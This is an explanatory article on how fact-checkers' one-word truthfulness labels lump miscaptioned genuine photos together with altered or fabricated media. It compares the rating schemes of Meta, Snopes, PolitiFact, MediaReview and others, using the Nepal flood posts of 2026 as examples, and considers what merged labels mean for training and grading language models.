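# How truthfulness labels merge miscaptioned genuine content with fabrication

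## What are the different ways a post or an answer can be wrong?

A truthfulness label is a short verdict on whether something is accurate, such as "true", "half true", "misleading" or "false". Professional fact-checkers attach these labels to social media posts and to politicians' statements. Researchers collect the labels into datasets, which developers use, along with their own labels, to train and test language models, the programs behind chatbots. A label is usually only a word or two long, which leaves little room to explain what is wrong. If one person posts a real photograph with the wrong date, another fabricates a photograph, and a third multiplies a death toll by ten, all three posts can be labeled "false". A label that covers different kinds of error is a merged label.

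Giving miscaptioned and fabricated content the same label matters more for some uses than others. "False" may be enough for someone deciding whether to share a post, but someone looking for evidence of a past flood needs to know whether the picture is real.

### One photograph of a flood

Suppose a resident of a river town photographed its flooded main street in July 2016, during a flood that killed forty people, and nobody has edited the photo. A post that shows the photo with the correct town, date and death toll is accurate.

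A user can easily turn an accurate post about a flooded street into a false one. The caption can give the wrong town, perhaps one that really did flood this week, or the wrong year, so that a street that is now dry appears to be under water today. The user can also edit the photograph to raise the water to the upper windows, or replace it with an AI-generated image of the street. Or they can leave the picture and caption unchanged and add a false claim that four hundred people died.

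The Quint, an Indian news site, obtained the original camera file of a flood picture that users had posted as a recent scene from India. The file was dated 19 July 2016, and the flood was in Bangladesh. Two Indian newspapers had already misused the same picture in 2019, and an organisation had used it in an appeal for flood victims in Nepal. Annie Lab's *False* (2020) describes an old photo of a flooded room that users passed off as a scene from that year's floods in China. Somebody had added floating rubbish to the photo, much of it identical copies of the same objects. The water was real, but the post was wrong about the date and the country as well as the rubbish, so a single post can contain several errors.

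Within a day of the flash flood that struck the border of Nepal and Tibet on 26 August 2026, posts about it showed nearly the whole range of errors. Nicholas's *Fake flood footage inundates social media after Nepal disaster*, written for the Australian news agency AAP, gave a single verdict, "False", to a batch of posts that included AI-made pictures, footage of a 2021 landslide in Japan and a clip of a 2025 mudslide in India. Only the explanation under the verdict separates the AI-made items from the footage of other countries.

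### Four questions

Four questions distinguish these cases. Is the media item (the photo, video or recording) genuine? Does its description correctly identify what and whom it shows, and where and when it was made? Is the claim true? Is anything essential left out? *VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026), a test for automated fact-checkers, scores nearly the same four properties.

A claim is the statement being judged, and a caption such as "this photo shows yesterday's flood" is itself a claim. If the caption is the post's only claim, asking whether it describes the photo correctly is the same as asking whether the claim is true. These become separate questions when the post also states something about the flood, as each post in this table does.

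| Post | Media item genuine? | Described correctly? | Claim about the flood true? | Anything essential left out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photo, right town and date; "forty people died" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Original photo, wrong town; "the river burst its banks there this week" (it did) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Original photo, right town, wrong year; "the town is under water again" (it is dry) | Yes | No | No | No |
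| Photo with the water raised, right town and date; "forty people died" | No | Only in part | Yes | No |
| AI-made picture posing as a photo; "forty people died" | No | No | Yes | No |
| The same AI-made picture, marked as AI-made; "forty people died" | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Original photo, right town and date; "four hundred people died" | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Original photo, right town and date; "engineers opened the dam that morning" (true, but they did it to stop the dam bursting) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

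The answers vary independently, except that nobody can truthfully describe an invented picture as a photograph of the flood. Its maker has to either admit the invention, which is no error, or describe the picture falsely. The same reasoning applies to satire in the rules of schema.org, a shared vocabulary that websites use to make their content readable to machines. *SatireOrParodyContent* covers humorous work presented as humour, while a reshare of the same work without that context more likely counts as "missing context".

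The errors in the table have standard names. A genuine item is *miscaptioned* if it comes with a false account of what it shows, including the people, place or time. An item edited so that it misleads is *altered*, and an invented one is *fabricated*. A claim that is true at its core but overstates size, certainty or scope is an *exaggeration*. Accurate material that misleads by omission has *missing context*, although many fact-checkers also use that phrase for miscaptioning.

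The word "genuine" is ambiguous when a real recording shows a staged event. After the August flood, users shared a video of women's bodies strewn on the ground. According to Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026), the women were alive and acting, and the clip had been on Instagram since 3 July. Borkotoky (2026), in *How To Tell If A Disaster Video Is AI-Generated Or Fake*, points out that no AI detector would have caught it. Whether such a clip counts as genuine content with a false caption or as fabrication depends on whether "genuine" refers to the recording or to the event, so anyone designing a labelling scheme has to choose one meaning.

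### The claim and the media item

Much confusion comes from reading a label on the claim as a label on the media item. When a fact-checker writes "false" over the flood photo captioned with the wrong town, the word applies to the claim that the photo shows that town, but a hurried reader may conclude that the photo is fake. Readers can also make the opposite mistake and take "authentic video" to mean that the person speaking in the video is right.

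In 2019 the Duke Reporters' Lab, a journalism research centre, began work on MediaReview, a tagging system that rates media separately from the claims made in or about it. Nieman Lab's *Is this video "missing context," "transformed," or "edited"?* (2020) describes the draft with two examples. An edited video that made the American politician Nancy Pelosi seem drunk received "Transformed" for the video and "False" for the claim that she was drunk. A campaign advertisement for Donald Trump received "Authentic" for the video, "False" for a claim about illegal immigration, and "Exaggeration" for a claim about jobs. The schema.org definitions follow the same approach. An item rated *OriginalMediaContent* is unaltered but may still contain false claims. *DecontextualizedContent* covers an unaltered image presented as being from another time or place, and one item can carry both ratings.

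Fact-checkers do not always find these distinctions easy to apply. Duke Reporters' Lab's *MediaReview* (2022) reports that much of what they checked during the trial was original video of people saying false things, and that the Lab concluded it had to explain the "Original" rating more clearly.

A clip of an elephant carrying a man out of floodwater shows how far apart the two judgements can drift. Users posted it as a scene from the Nepal flood. It had been online for weeks by then, so five fact-checkers had no trouble agreeing that it did not show Nepal. They disagreed about the clip:

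- Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) on the elephant called it authentic and placed it in India.
- Atkinson, in *AI content masquerades as Nepal flood disaster coverage*, also treated it as a real incident in India, under a "False" verdict that it shared with AI-made clips.
- Full Fact's *Clip of elephant rescuing man does not show this week’s flood* (2026) could not establish where the footage came from and, for the fact-checking scheme run by Facebook's owner Meta, rated the claim "missing context".
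- Facta's *Questo filmato non ritrae un elefante che salva una persona durante l’esondazione* (2026) judged it very probably AI-made, because the man climbs the trunk without effort and turns in ways a body does not.
- The Sri Lankan desk of Fact Crescendo, as Borkotoky reports, found physically impossible details and got the same answer from a detection tool.

The evidence that the clip is AI-generated looks stronger. Lead Stories and Atkinson relied on earlier uploads whose captions mentioned floods in the Indian state of Assam, but an earlier upload can prove that a clip is old without proving that the scene took place. Still, detection tools make mistakes, and nobody had found whoever made the clip. If each question were recorded separately, all five entries on whether the clip shows Nepal would match, while those on whether it is real would be two yeses, two noes and a blank.

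Miscaptioned pictures and fabricated ones call for different checks and different remedies, though there is a reasonable case for grouping them together. *Misleading Captions*, a page accompanying a gallery of miscaptioned pictures, holds that photographs do not explain themselves. It therefore treats photo and caption as a single unit and counts a false caption as photo fakery, on a par with retouching. That seems right as an account of the viewer's experience, since someone fooled by the old flood photo is as thoroughly fooled as someone who saw an invented one. But Anika K (2026), in *Fact-Check*, relied on different evidence for each of two supposed Nepal videos. A reverse image search traced a video of a herd of elephants in a river to news reports of a rescue in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh on 25 August, the day before the flood. For a video of a collapsing street, the search found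 no credible source, and the evidence of fabrication came from an AI detector and from trees that appeared out of nowhere. A new caption makes the elephant video usable, but the street video remains worthless as a record of anything.

### Kind and degree

Errors differ in kind, which is the way a claim is wrong, and in degree, which is how far it is from the truth. "Four hundred died" and "forty-five died" are both exaggerations, but they differ greatly in degree. Miscaptioning also has degrees. The caption for the elephants in Uttar Pradesh had the date wrong by a day and put them on the wrong side of a border, while the caption for the landslide in Japan had the date wrong by five years and the location wrong by most of a continent.

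How wrong a post is can also change while the kind of error stays the same. The X post with the Indian mudslide clip also said that thousands had died. On 27 August, when Nicholas checked it, the confirmed toll in Nepal was 160, with 558 people missing. By 2 September, Facta was citing official figures of more than a thousand dead and more than four thousand missing across the disaster area. Within a week, the post's death toll had become much closer to the truth, but the clip was still miscaptioned.

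Stepped rating scales, such as a count of Pinocchios or a range from "Mostly False" to "Pants on Fire", mainly measure how false a claim is. Labels like Snopes's "miscaptioned" rating describe the kind of error. Mixing the two causes problems because no kind of error is always worse than another.

The best-known list of kinds has a little of this trouble itself. In 2017 Claire Wardle's organisation First Draft, which wrote guides for newsrooms, published seven types of misleading content as an alternative to the catch-all "fake news". First Draft's *Understanding Information disorder*, Wardle's later guide, defines them with examples:

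- satire or parody, which can fool people once it travels without its source;
- false connection, meaning a headline that the article does not live up to;
- misleading content, such as a selective quotation or a massaged statistic;
- false context, meaning genuine material in a false frame;
- imposter content, which borrows the name or logo of a trusted source;
- manipulated content, meaning genuine material that someone has altered;
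- fabricated content, which is wholly false.

Wardle calls the list a spectrum, with satire at one end and fabrication at the other. It works as a spectrum of how much of an item is invented, but not as a ranking of harm, as Wardle's own examples show. A television comedy show fabricated a video of a pig saving a drowning goat. An account in a Russian disinformation campaign used a genuine photo of a Muslim woman walking past a victim of the 2017 Westminster Bridge attack to present her as indifferent. Few people would consider the fabricated pig video the more serious deception.

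False context covers more than miscaptioning. In one of Wardle's cases, someone posted a genuine video of a broken voting machine as evidence of serious voter fraud. Officials had taken the machine out of use, and the voter had voted again on another one. The video could mislead people even if it was posted with the correct date and place.

*The Washington Post* introduced a set of terms for manipulated video in 2019. In First Draft's *What's behind the Washington Post's guide to manipulated video*, Glenn Kessler, the newspaper's fact-checking editor, explains its three categories, "Missing Context", "Deceptive Editing" and "Malicious Transformation", which divide into six types. Kessler wanted other newsrooms and the platforms to use the same terms, but conceded that the *Post* had not tested them with audiences. MediaReview grew out of this guide.

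### The same errors in text

These distinctions also apply to text. Wardle describes a real *Miami Herald* story to which someone added a paragraph about threats to another school, an alteration like the raised water. The report that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump was entirely fabricated.

For a chatbot's answer, the closest counterpart of the miscaptioned photo is a misattributed source. Suppose a user asks whether floods are becoming more common, and the chatbot replies that they have doubled nationwide, citing a paper. The paper may exist but have measured a single river and found no such thing, which makes it like the old photo with the wrong town. Or the chatbot may have made up the paper, including its title and authors, which makes it like the AI-made street. A search for the title exposes the made-up paper in a minute, but someone has to read the real one to discover that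 it doesn't support the claim.

Neither error settles whether floods have doubled. The claim could be true even if its citation is useless, just as forty people did die in the flood shown in the AI-generated image. An answer that cites a paper correctly can still mislead if it changes "may have risen" to "has doubled" or omits that the paper's authors later withdrew the finding.

### How labels reach a language model

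Developers can train a language model on labelled posts, adjusting its internal numbers so that it becomes more likely to produce the same label for similar posts. If the wrong town, the raised water and the AI-made street are all labelled "false", the model can't tell them apart from the label alone. Developers also train models on labels without planning to, because the public web pages they use include fact-checks. Rothermel and colleagues found that models made larger errors on claims newer than their training data, which suggests that the models had absorbed some of the older verdicts.

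Labels also serve as reference answers in benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that researchers use to compare models. If the reference answer for the miscaptioned flood photo is "false", a model earns the mark whether it recognises that the photo is old or mistakes it for an AI fake, unless the test also asks for the reason. Developers consider benchmark scores when they decide which version of a model to keep.

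Labels affect a model most directly through the reward. In reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, the model writes answers and a grader scores them. The grader may be a person, a simple program or another model. The score is the reward, and training makes the kinds of answer that earn high rewards more likely. Suppose the grader gives 1 for a sound answer about floods and 0 for a faulty one. An answer that misreports a real paper and an answer that cites a made-up one both get 0. To give one of them 0.3 instead, the grader would first have to decide which is worse, and knowing the kind of error is not enough to decide that.

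## Where do fact-checkers' scales put a genuine photo with a false caption?

Suppose someone posts the genuine photo of the 2016 flood this week with the wrong town named in the caption. Under Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use*, which applies to posts on Facebook and Instagram, the right rating is "False". Snopes, an American fact-checking site, would rate it "Miscaptioned". Under *Our Labels & Standards*, Annie Lab's rules for student fact-checkers at the University of Hong Kong, it is "Misleading". All three organisations would have found the same mistake and would probably explain it in much the same way.

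### Meta's six ratings

Meta pays independent organisations to check posts on its platforms and defines the six ratings they choose from: False, Altered, Partly false, Missing context, Satire and True.

Meta's "False" rating is for content with no basis in fact, including fake quotations, reports of disasters that never happened, many conspiracy theories, and invented stories from websites posing as news outlets. The same rating also covers images, audio and video that are "authentic but offered as proof of an unrelated event". One of Meta's examples is a real photo that supposedly shows a town undamaged after an incident but was taken before it. Another is a video of a real confession by someone other than the person in the caption.

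"Altered" covers media that someone has edited or generated in a way that could mislead. Meta therefore separates the miscaptioned flood photo from an AI-made picture of a flood. But the photo with the water raised and the wholly invented street are both "Altered", although the first began as a record of a real flood. An invented quotation gets the same "False" rating as the miscaptioned photo, so anyone counting "False" ratings to learn how much people make up will also count miscaptioned photos. A picture with a clear AI label is exempt from "Altered", though a false claim posted with it can still get another rating.

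Exaggerations mostly belong under "Partly false", which covers wrong numbers, dates and times in an account of something that did happen. "Missing context" is for content that implies a false claim without stating it. Meta's example is an unaltered clip of a group chanting that their protest is peaceful, when the longer video shows the same people instigating violence. A clip is "Altered" if an editor cuts the word "not" out of "I will not do X", because the cut reverses the meaning.

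On this scale, it hardly matters how far off the caption on genuine footage is. The elephants in Uttar Pradesh and the landslide in Japan both count as authentic footage of an unrelated event. The boundary with "Partly false" is less clear. If someone posts a photo of the right flood in the right town but dates it a week late, a checker could defend either rating.

### What a rating does to a post

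The choice has consequences, which Meta's *How fact-checking works* sets out for countries outside the United States.

| Rating | Reach in the feed | Notice on the post | Allowed in ads | Penalties for repeat sharers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, Altered | Sharply reduced | Yes | No | Yes |
| Partly false | Reduced less | Yes | No | No |
| Missing context | Generally not reduced | Yes | No | No |
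| Satire, True | Not reduced | No, but Facebook appends the fact-check | Yes | No |

Accounts that repeatedly share "False" or "Altered" content face penalties including lower reach, removal from recommendations and loss of the right to earn money from posts. Meta labels "Missing context" posts and stops recommending them but, according to its *Fact-Checked Misinformation*, generally does not limit their distribution.

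"False" and "Altered" have the same consequences, so mistaking an AI-made clip for a real one with a false caption does not affect its reach, but choosing "missing context" does. Full Fact chose "missing context" for the elephant rescue clip, whose origin it could not establish. Meta's definition of that rating expressly excludes media in a false context. By Meta's definitions, the clip was "False" if real and "Altered" if AI-made, and either rating would have cut its reach.

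Meta also adds the notice to identical or nearly identical copies. It generally leaves alone posts that make a similar claim in other words, because a small change of wording can make a false claim true. That is sensible for text. For a photo, the result depends largely on whether Meta compares only the picture or the picture with its caption, which Meta doesn't specify. If a matching picture is enough, a resident who posts the 2016 photo with the correct town and year could receive a notice because someone else posted it with the wrong ones.

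### Where Meta's programme still runs

Meta ended the programme in the United States in spring 2025. Ten American organisations lost their contracts as a result, while Meta's website listed similar arrangements in about 119 countries, according to PolitiFact, one of the ten. XYZ's *Meta’s fact-checking U-turn* reports that Meta has kept both of its partners in Poland, Demagog and AFP Polska.

Latin America may be next to lose Meta's fact-checking programme. In September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes, in which users write corrections to other users' posts, in sixteen Spanish-speaking countries in the region. Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026) notes that Meta left out Brazil, its largest market there. During the test, the public sees no notes and professional fact-checking continues unchanged. But Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes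 in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* (2026) reports that Meta plans to publish notes and move away from the fact-checking programme once it is confident that the system works. Meta has given no date for this.

The advantage of a note over a rating is that its writer can say the flood photo is real and dates from 2016, but most posts never get a note. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, looked at Instagram posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025, and found a corrective note on 3.0% of them. On X, where Community Notes began, the figure was 20.5%. Meta replied that its system is young and that notes now label twice as many posts a day as the American fact-checking programme did. Indicator's findings and Meta's claim can both be true if note writers and professional fact-checkers pick different posts. The Oversight Board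 (2026), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, urged the company not to treat notes as a replacement for fact-checking, partly because note writers often rely on fact-checks.

### The same five cases on other scales

Snopes reserves "Miscaptioned" for photos and videos that are real, with no digital manipulation, but come with text that misdescribes their origin, context or meaning. Readers can therefore learn from the label both that the item is genuine and that its description is wrong. Snopes used it heavily after October 2023, when users passed off unrelated footage as scenes from the war between Israel and Hamas. The label doesn't cover posts that combine an edited image with a false caption. The old photo of a flooded room had a false caption, for example, but it doesn't qualify as "Miscaptioned" because somebody had added floating rubbish to it.

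PolitiFact rates statements in six steps: True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False and Pants on Fire. A "Half True" statement is partly accurate but leaves out important details or takes things out of context. A "Mostly False" statement has some truth in it but ignores critical facts, and a "Pants on Fire" statement is both inaccurate and ridiculous. The scale suits politicians' claims, many of which are partly right, but is much less useful for a caption that names the wrong town. A miscaptioned photo and an AI-made one would both most likely be rated "False", and either could drop to "Pants on Fire" only if the claim were ridiculous.

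The scale in AAP FactCheck's *Verdicts* has five such steps and adds "Misleading", for claims that are accurate in parts but present information incorrectly, out of context or incompletely. No part of the claim that the footage from Japan showed Nepal was accurate, which may be why Nicholas, writing for AAP, rated it "False", as with the AI-made pictures.

In the Philippines, VERA Files (2020) rates a claim "Fake" if it is completely fabricated and "False" if it contradicts official records, laws or scientific studies. An invented claim that official records contradict fits both, because "Fake" depends on where the claim came from and "False" on the evidence against it. Neither rating suits a genuine photo with a false caption. The nearest is "Misleading", for a truth twisted into another meaning, "usually maliciously". If only the year is wrong, "Inaccurate" fits at least as well, since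 it covers mistakes in dates and figures, including innocent ones.

Contributors to Community Notes on X who consider a post misleading tick one or more reasons rather than choosing a rating. The options are a factual error, a digitally altered photo or video, outdated information, a misrepresentation or missing context, an unverified claim presented as fact, satire that people might take literally, and something else. X publishes these ticks in its open data. Readers see only the written note, and only if contributors who have previously held different viewpoints broadly agree that it is helpful (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026, *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*).

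The table sorts five posts about the flood. Four are already familiar: the original photo captioned with the wrong town, the photo edited to raise the water, the AI-made image of a street presented as a photo, and the claim of four hundred deaths. The fifth is an unaltered clip that shows the mayor saying engineers opened the dam but ends before the mayor explains that the dam would otherwise have burst. Where no definition directly covers a post, the table gives the rating with the closest wording.

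| System | Miscaptioned | Altered | Fabricated | Exaggerated | Cut short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | False | Altered | Altered (an invented quotation: False) | Partly false | Missing context |
| Snopes | Miscaptioned | Not "Miscaptioned" | Not "Miscaptioned" | A step of degree | A step of degree |
| PolitiFact | False | False | False or Pants on Fire | Depends on the size of the error | Half True or Mostly False |
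| AAP FactCheck | False | False | False | Mostly False or False | Misleading |
| VERA Files | Misleading or Inaccurate | Misleading | Fake | Inaccurate | Needs context |
| Annie Lab | Misleading | False | False | False | Misleading |
| Community Notes (reasons ticked) | Missing context, outdated information or both | Altered photo or video | Altered photo or video | Factual error | Missing context |
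| MediaReview | Missing Context | Transformed | No clear category | Original | Missing Context |

For pictures, "False" has nearly opposite meanings at Meta and Annie Lab. Meta uses it for unaltered pictures presented in a false context and has another rating for doctored ones, while Annie Lab uses it for doctored pictures and labels unaltered ones "Misleading". Pooling the two organisations' "False" photographs would therefore combine mostly real ones from Meta with mostly doctored ones from Annie Lab. "Missing context" is just as unreliable. MediaReview, which Facebook helped design, uses it as the standard category for miscaptioned photos, but Meta's definition of the same phrase excludes them.

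### Verdicts in headlines and sentences

News agencies often describe the kind of error even when the label omits it. Tsek.ph, a Philippine site that gathers fact-checks from several organisations, lists AFP's articles under short labels. An April 2025 article headlined "Video of Bernie Sanders rally misrepresented as 'pro-Duterte demonstration'" has the label "FALSE". Another article from the same day, about a news report that the supposed outlet never published, has the same label. Sorting by label therefore groups a real video with an invented report, although readers can tell them apart from the headlines. A doctored Facebook post from the same batch has a separate label, "ALTERED".

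Reuters usually opens its verdict with a word such as "Miscaptioned", "Altered" or "False", then explains in a sentence or two what the item really shows. This works well for readers, but researchers who compare agencies have to sort the varied wording into categories. For *Fact-Checkers as New Journalistic Mediators*, researchers coded 860 articles from the verification units of Reuters, AFP, the German agency DPA and the Spanish agency EFE. Their instructions put "miscaptioned" under "partially false" and "false context" under "false", although both phrases can describe the same genuine photo with a false caption.

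The researchers counted 38.2% of the Reuters verdicts as partially false and 51.4% as false. At AFP's Brazilian unit, they counted 90.9% as false and none as partially false. The two units may well have checked different material, but some of that gap could come from wording. If Reuters wrote "miscaptioned" and AFP wrote "false" about the same video, the researchers would have recorded two different degrees of falsehood.

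### ClaimReview and MediaReview

Fact-checkers can also add their verdicts to an article in a form that software can read. ClaimReview, which the Duke Reporters' Lab began developing in 2015, is a set of hidden tags that record the claim, who made it, who checked it and the verdict. Publishers can word the verdict however they like and can add a number showing where it falls on their own scale. One site can therefore tag a photo "Miscaptioned" while another tags the same photo "False", and anyone who wants to combine their verdicts has to work out how the labels correspond.

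MediaReview, the companion system for the media item itself, uses a fixed list of categories, which the Lab revised in *New Media Types*, a proposal from June 2020:

- Original (previously "Authentic"): no sign of misleading alteration.
- Missing Context: an unaltered item presented inaccurately.
- Cropped: part of a larger image, shown on its own to mislead.
- Edited: material rearranged, joined together or cut out in large portions.
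- Transformed: visual elements or sounds added, removed or changed, including synthetic voices.
- Staged: made with actors or otherwise contrived, such as a screenshot of a fake tweet.
- Satire/Parody: political or humorous commentary presented as such.

The "Staged" label covers the video of women playing dead after the Nepal flood, which would otherwise fall between genuine and fabricated. The list is weaker on AI-made pictures. For an image, "Transformed" means adding or deleting elements, which assumes there was an original image. The Lab wrote its proposal before image generators were widely available, and the list had no obvious category for a generated picture of a street that never existed.

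A checker using both systems could tag the old flood photo "False" in ClaimReview and "Missing Context" in MediaReview. The AI-made photo could also be tagged "False" in ClaimReview but get a different label in MediaReview. Few checkers had used both systems this way by February 2022. By then, according to the Duke Reporters' Lab, 177 organisations had tagged 136,744 articles with ClaimReview, while 43 had made 1,156 MediaReview entries in trials. Those counts are nearly five years old, so they are a poor guide to current use.

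Newsrooms' incentive to add the tags depends on technology companies using them, and Duke Reporters' Lab's *What is MediaReview?* (2020) acknowledges that the companies are free to ignore them. In June 2025, Google announced that it would stop displaying ClaimReview verdicts in ordinary search results, though it kept them in Fact Check Explorer, its search tool for fact-checks. A small newsroom now has less reason to fill in one set of tags, and even less to fill in two.

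### The case for calling it "False"

The main defence of "False" is that fact-checkers rate claims, and the claim made with the photo is false. Snopes' *Fact Check Ratings* states that each rating applies to the specific wording of the claim. A checker who rated only the photo's authenticity would have to call an old flood picture "true" even when someone was using it to frighten people in a town that wasn't flooded.

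Rating the claim also lets a checker publish sooner. The five checkers who looked at the elephant clip could have ruled out Nepal as the location without settling whether the elephant existed. If a scale requires a choice between "miscaptioned" and "fabricated", the checker has to guess or delay the verdict until someone knows which is true.

The defence is sound for someone who reads the whole article. After the claim and the verdict, a few paragraphs explain that the photo is real and comes from 2016, so this reader loses little if the verdict is one blunt word.

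Many people never open the article, though. On Facebook the notice appears on the post, where the photo is usually the largest element and the caption may be a line of small type, so "False" can easily look like a verdict on the photo. X's contributors can attach a note to a picture so that it also appears on other posts with that picture. This makes sense for an AI fake but is risky for a real photo, which somebody else may caption correctly. People who compile datasets may keep the verdict and drop the explanation. In each case the rating is still correct about the claim, but the person who sees it either doesn't have the claim or applies the rating to the wrong thing. Finding out how often readers make that mistake requires experiments, because the definitions of the ratings can't show it.

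The verdict also depends on which claim the checker chooses to rate. If a post illustrates a true report of a flood with a photo of the wrong town, two careful checkers can give it opposite ratings, one by rating the report and the other by rating the claim that the photo shows that flood. Snopes says it uses more ratings than "true" and "false" because a one-word assessment can itself mislead.

### A family photo with an AI watermark

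On 28 November 2026 Ro Khanna, a member of the US Congress from California, posted a photo of himself and his father watching the football game between Michigan and Ohio State. OpenAI's verification tool detected a SynthID watermark, a hidden signal that the company's image tools leave in their output. When people asked about the picture, Khanna said he had used AI to blur some family photos in it, and he posted a version with those photos blocked out. He added that a vent in the room really does look the way it appears in the picture.

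In *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026), Lead Stories ran the second version through the same tool, which found no watermark, and through a detector from the company Hive, which rated AI content as unlikely. These results and Khanna's explanation make an invented scene improbable, but the results don't prove that the picture came straight from a camera, since some AI tools don't leave this watermark and detectors make mistakes.

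The first version was therefore an edited picture of a real evening, with an accurate caption. Most scales have no label for that. Snopes's "Miscaptioned" does not fit, because the caption was accurate and the picture had been digitally edited. Under Meta's definitions, the edit is not "Altered" unless it could mislead people about something with no basis in fact, and blurring family pictures could hardly do that. In MediaReview the photo could even be "Original", which excludes only misleading alterations. These answers all depend on whether the edit misleads, which a watermark detector cannot measure.

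Thompson (2026), in *FAKE Image NOT From Reuters Shows Moroccan Officer Throwing Rocks At Migrant*, got the same result from the same tool for a very different picture. Users had credited Reuters with a photo of a Moroccan police officer about to drop a rock on a migrant near the Spanish territory of Ceuta. Reuters had not published it. Somebody had made the image with OpenAI's tools, although it closely resembled a real scene that people had filmed from several angles. Lead Stories labelled this image "Made With AI".

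The claim about Khanna's photo was that it had a watermark because AI had generated it. That claim is false, so a checker who rated it as worded would have had to label a genuine family photo "False". Lead Stories used the label "Privacy Edit" instead.

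## How much false content is genuine material in a false setting?

Edited photos with accurate captions, like Khanna's, are rare, but fact-checkers routinely handle existing pictures with false captions. In the largest survey, these miscaptioned pictures outnumbered altered and invented pictures combined. That survey ended in 2023, just as AI-made pictures were multiplying. Europe's main network of fact-checkers now counts AI-made media every month but publishes no matching count of miscaptioned media, so recent estimates have to rely on several partial counts.

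### A survey of 136,000 fact-checks

*AMMEBA* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), a project by Google and several fact-checking organisations, examined nearly 136,000 English-language fact-checks with ClaimReview tags from 166 websites. They dated from the mid-1990s to November 2023. The study excluded articles that covered several claims or did not find the claim false or misleading.

Over two years, 83 trained raters in India and the United States read the articles and answered questions about them. They first decided whether the claim depended on a picture, video or recording, meaning that without it the claim would make no sense, lose its evidence or be much less convincing. In recent years about 80% of claims did. If the claim used an image, and the original post or an archived copy was still online, raters then recorded how the image misled. They relied on the fact-check for this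 and were told not to judge the claim themselves.

One image in the collection showed the Marina Bay Sands resort in Singapore, which a user had passed off as a hotel in Nakuru, Kenya. Another showed a flooded subway with a digitally added shark.

The raters used three main categories, and an image could belong to more than one:

- **Context manipulation** is a false statement about what an image shows, where it came from or what sort of thing it is. The Singapore resort belongs here.
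- **Content manipulation** means that someone altered the image or generated it, as with the shark.
- **Text-based images** make their false claim in words, and nothing else in the picture matters to it.

Context manipulations were the largest group at every point with enough data, followed by text-based images and then content manipulations. The order matches the effort involved, since a false caption requires no work on the image, while editing a shark into a photo of a subway takes some skill with software.

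AI-made images were a tiny part of content manipulations until 2023, then rose so fast that by the autumn they were nearly as common as conventional photo edits. Content manipulations as a whole still had not overtaken context manipulations when the raters stopped work.

These results don show that most of the images were untouched photographs, because raters also recorded a context manipulation when someone reposted an edited joke picture without the joke or passed off fan art as a film still. In more than half of the context manipulations, the false description was written on the image itself, so someone had added text even if the scene underneath was real. About 40% did not fit any of the narrower types, such as a wrong date, place or identity. The survey is therefore strong evidence that people misdescribe existing pictures more often than they doctor or invent them, but weaker evidence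 of how many false posts resemble the 2016 flood photo with the wrong town.

### Two smaller collections

Brennen, Simon and colleagues studied fact-checks about the pandemic in *Types, sources, and claims of COVID-19 misinformation* (2020). According to Dufour and colleagues' summary, false context accounted for a significant part of the misinformation that used media, and altered content for a much smaller part. The study predates the wide availability of image generators, so it can only serve as a baseline.

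Most of the biggest contributors to the Google survey were American, British or Indian sites. In *Image, Tell me your story!*, Tonglet, Moens and Gurevych (2024) collected 1,676 images that Factly in India, PesaCheck in Kenya and 211Check in South Sudan had checked between 2019 and 2023. The collection, 5Pils, is named after five questions fact-checkers ask about a picture: whether it has been used before, who made it, when, where and why. The researchers used GPT-4 to extract the answers from each fact-checking article, and three students checked its work on a sample of 50.

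One example is a picture that supposedly showed an Indian plane evacuating people from Kabul in 2021. Fact-checkers found that it was taken aboard an American plane in the Philippines in 2013. They often trace such pictures with a reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies, and 86% of the articles in the collection mention one. This figure doesn't measure the share of miscaptioned pictures, because the same search can find the original of an altered photo. But the search is little use for a newly generated picture, so the figure suggests that these three organisations spent most of their time on older pictures or altered versions of them.

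### AI-made media since 2023

The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) asks its member fact-checkers each month how many of their articles dealt with content created or manipulated with AI. The table gives its figures for four months, covering the European Union and Norway.

| Month | Fact-checks | Involving AI-made or AI-altered content | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1,722 | 210 | 12% |
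| December 2025 | 1,605 | 252 | 16% |
| June 2026 | 1,361 | 210 | 15% |
| September 2026 | 1,525 | 235 | 15% |

October's share was a record when EDMO (2025) published it, and EDMO's *La désinformation générée par l'IA progresse et crée des réalités parallèles* (2026) reported another record for December. The share dropped in May and rose by four percentage points in June, according to EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026). EDMO's *After Ceuta, Disinformation Fuels Racism and Religious Intolerance* (2026) describes a similar recovery in September after a drop in August. The share did not pass the previous December's level in June or September.

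These percentages are shares of all fact-checks, including those of purely written claims. If about 80% of the September articles covered claims that relied on media, as in the Google survey, AI content would make up roughly 19% of those articles (15.4 divided by 0.8). This conversion is rough because the 80% figure comes from English-language fact-checks up to 2023, while the September articles are European and from 2026. Rothermel and colleagues found a higher share, with AI-generated media exceeding 25% of the claims in their collection by late 2025.

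The other 85% of EDMO's fact-checks cover more than miscaptioned material. They include invented quotations, such as one in which the Swedish footballer Lucas Bergvall supposedly pleaded with female admirers to stop voting for mass migration. The AI figure also includes content that is only partly fabricated. During the World Cup, for example, people used AI to insert racist remarks into the words of real match commentators.

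Still, these figures make it unlikely that AI-made media have overtaken miscaptioned media overall. False context was the largest group in 2023, and it would have to have fallen below about a fifth of the claims that rely on media, or below about a quarter if Rothermel and colleagues' figure is more accurate.

### Wars

The Israeli Internet Association analysed 592 fact-checks from the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, produced by 50 organisations in 23 countries. The Jerusalem Post reports that more than 70% of the false content used real material with a false time, place or framing, while about a fifth was made with AI. Its article nevertheless opens with Iran's use of AI.

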